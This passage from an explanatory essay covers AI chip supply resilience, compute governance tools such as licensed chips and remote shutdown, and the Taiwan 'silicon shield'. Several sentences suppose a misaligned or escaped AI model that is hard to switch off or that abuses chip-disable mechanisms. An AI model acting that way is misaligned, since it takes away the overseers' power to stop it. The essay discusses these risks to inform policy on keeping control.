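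China is trying to replace foreign suppliers altogether. In 2024 it created a third national chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. This makes China's fabs less efficient for now, but gives its toolmakers customers and practice. China is accepting worse chips in peacetime to get a supply that other countries can't cut off.

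### Resilience of what?

AI companies, their users and governments want different things from resilience. A company wants to keep adding chips. A hospital wants the AI it already uses to keep working. A government may want to be sure it can shut down a dangerous system.

Keeping the industry growing is by far the most expensive of these. To replace six months of the deliveries expected in 2027, companies would need about 45 million H100-equivalents, nearly 80% of all the AI compute expected to exist at the end of 2026. Keeping existing services running takes much less, because a data centre doesn't stop when deliveries do. If 8% of chips fail each year, a data centre with 15% more chips than it needs can run without new ones for

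$$\frac{\ln 1.15}{-\ln 0.92} \approx 1.7 \text{ years},$$

or about 20 months. In a real shortage, AI companies could also move chips from training new models to serving customers. A government that wants to protect hospitals and payment systems should therefore worry less about chip factories than about backup power, copies of data in other countries, and staff who can manage without AI.

Staff like that would also make it easier to stop a dangerous system. If hospitals, banks and power grids all depended on one model, officials might hesitate to switch it off even after it had started to misbehave. They could act sooner if those services could run without it, but they would also need the legal authority to shut down data centres, people who knew how to do it, and a backup method in case the first failed.

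Other resilience measures could make AI harder to stop. A data centre with its own power plant keeps running when the grid fails, but also when officials cut it off from the grid. Fifty small sites are harder to bomb than one large one, and also harder to close. Software that runs on any chip would also make a stolen or escaped model easier to run.

### Using the chip supply as a brake

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that chips are the easiest ingredient of AI for governments to control. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models almost for free, but a chip is a physical object that officials can count and withhold. Because the supply chain has chokepoints, a government also needs the cooperation of only a few suppliers. Controls could leave ordinary computers alone, since data centre AI chips made up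 less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022.

Governments could use this control to make cloud companies refuse large amounts of compute to developers that haven't passed a safety audit. A more drastic option is to build chips that slow down or stop unless a regulator periodically renews their digital licence. The largest training runs could also require approval from several governments or auditors, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them.

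These methods work at very different speeds. Refusing to sell new chips can slow the next generation of AI, but it can't stop a dangerous model already running on installed chips. Licences could stop those chips if the makers had built in the mechanism beforehand. But hackers, or a misaligned AI, might use the same mechanism to disable computers that people depend on. Sastry and colleagues think remote shutdown may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

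Having more suppliers makes a supply cutoff harder to organise. Suppose $n$ countries can make advanced AI chips. Each has a 10% chance of losing its factories in the next decade, and an 80% chance of agreeing to cut off a dangerous project. If these chances are independent, the world loses all its factories with probability $0.1^n$, while every supplier agrees to the cutoff with probability $0.8^n$:

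| Countries making AI chips | Chance that all lose their factories | Chance that all agree to a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 80% |
| Two | 1% | 64% |
| Three | 0.1% | 51% |
| Five | 0.001% | 33% |

In this example, adding a second country removes most of the risk of losing everything. Going from two countries to five adds little protection against a total loss, but roughly halves the chance of a complete cutoff. More countries would still help limit partial losses. However, real governments don't decide independently. The Netherlands and Japan, for example, joined American restrictions on chipmaking machines in 2023.

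Resilience and control therefore conflict only mildly when new factories open in allied countries. TSMC's Arizona fabs protect the chip supply against a war over Taiwan and give the US government more control over chips. They also still need ASML's machines. If ASML stopped work, existing fabs could keep producing until they ran short of parts or engineers to service the machines, so the shock would be less sudden than losing TSMC. But a country that ASML refused to supply would struggle to build competitive new fabs. Spreading out the fabs while leaving lithography concentrated could preserve much of this control and still remove the most dangerous single point of failure.

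### Building around the brake

The strongest reason to doubt this strategy is that a brake controlled by one country gives others a reason to build supply chains that avoid it. Sastry and colleagues warn that denying AI chips to China encourages it to build a supply chain without American involvement. In time, this could leave the two countries less dependent on each other and make AI harder to govern through chips. China's chip fund and its reported equipment rule fit this warning, though China wanted its own chip industry long before the United States restricted AI chips.

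The United States has also used its control mainly to stay ahead of China. Its chip export controls slow Chinese developers regardless of how careful they are, and leave American developers free to move as fast as they like. Chinese officials therefore have little reason to see the controls as a safety measure.

But building a separate supply chain takes a long time. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei will still be far behind Nvidia in 2028, American control over chips could matter for years, perhaps long enough if dangerous AI arrives soon. Better algorithms may be a bigger problem, because they reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability. This makes control over chips a weaker brake on AI, even if China never catches up in chipmaking.

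Other countries would have less reason to build around a brake they helped control. If the United States and China could each block the largest training runs in both countries, neither could use the system just to get ahead. However, Sastry and colleagues point out that a veto would give each government enormous power, including the power to block useful research. The two countries would also have to build the system before a crisis, because neither would be likely to give an enemy a veto during a war.

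### Would Taiwan be safer if the world needed it less?

Taiwan's chip industry may help to prevent a war that would destroy it, an idea known as the "silicon shield". If China attacked, it would lose chips that its own economy needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island. The shield could weaken if factories elsewhere made Taiwan less important.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that American export controls have already changed this calculation. China has less to lose from a war now that it can't buy Taiwan's best AI chips, while the United States depends on them for its lead in AI. If Chinese leaders came to believe this lead would soon be permanent, they might attack partly to end it.

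American dependence could therefore either prevent a war or provoke one. Suppose it raises the chance that the United States would fight for Taiwan by $\Delta q$, that fighting the United States would cost China $L$, and that setting back American AI would be worth $B$ to China. Dependence then makes an attack less attractive only if

$$\Delta q \times L > B.$$

If dependence raises the chance of American intervention from 50% to 60%, it deters China as long as China thinks it would gain less than a tenth as much from the damage to American AI as it would lose by fighting the United States. China probably thinks so today, because a war between two nuclear powers could be ruinous, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think Chinese leaders may regard predictions of human-level AI as overblown. A breakthrough in an American laboratory could quickly change those leaders' minds.

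Neither effect is likely to decide whether there is a war. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China wanted Taiwan long before the AI boom and would still want it without TSMC. It adds that China wouldn't be weaning its AI industry off Taiwanese suppliers if its main aim were to capture the fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also expect politics to matter most.

The years before the new American factories are ready could be the most dangerous. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will gain any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. A Chinese leader who wanted to cripple American AI would therefore have reason to act before then, when losing Taiwan would do the most damage. Finishing the packaging plants sooner would shorten that period.

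Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, worries that the same investment could draw the United States into a war. He writes that TSMC's spending may come to look like "a large bribe" to secure American protection. The risk is real while the Arizona fabs still depend on Taiwan for packaging and research. Once the fabs can operate without Taiwan, the United States will have less economic reason to fight. Goldstein wants that outcome, though Taiwan has reason to fear it.

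The United States could restore part of the shield by letting China buy more Taiwanese-made chips. China would then have more to lose from a war over Taiwan, which would make one less likely. But the sales would also give Chinese developers more compute and narrow the American lead in AI.
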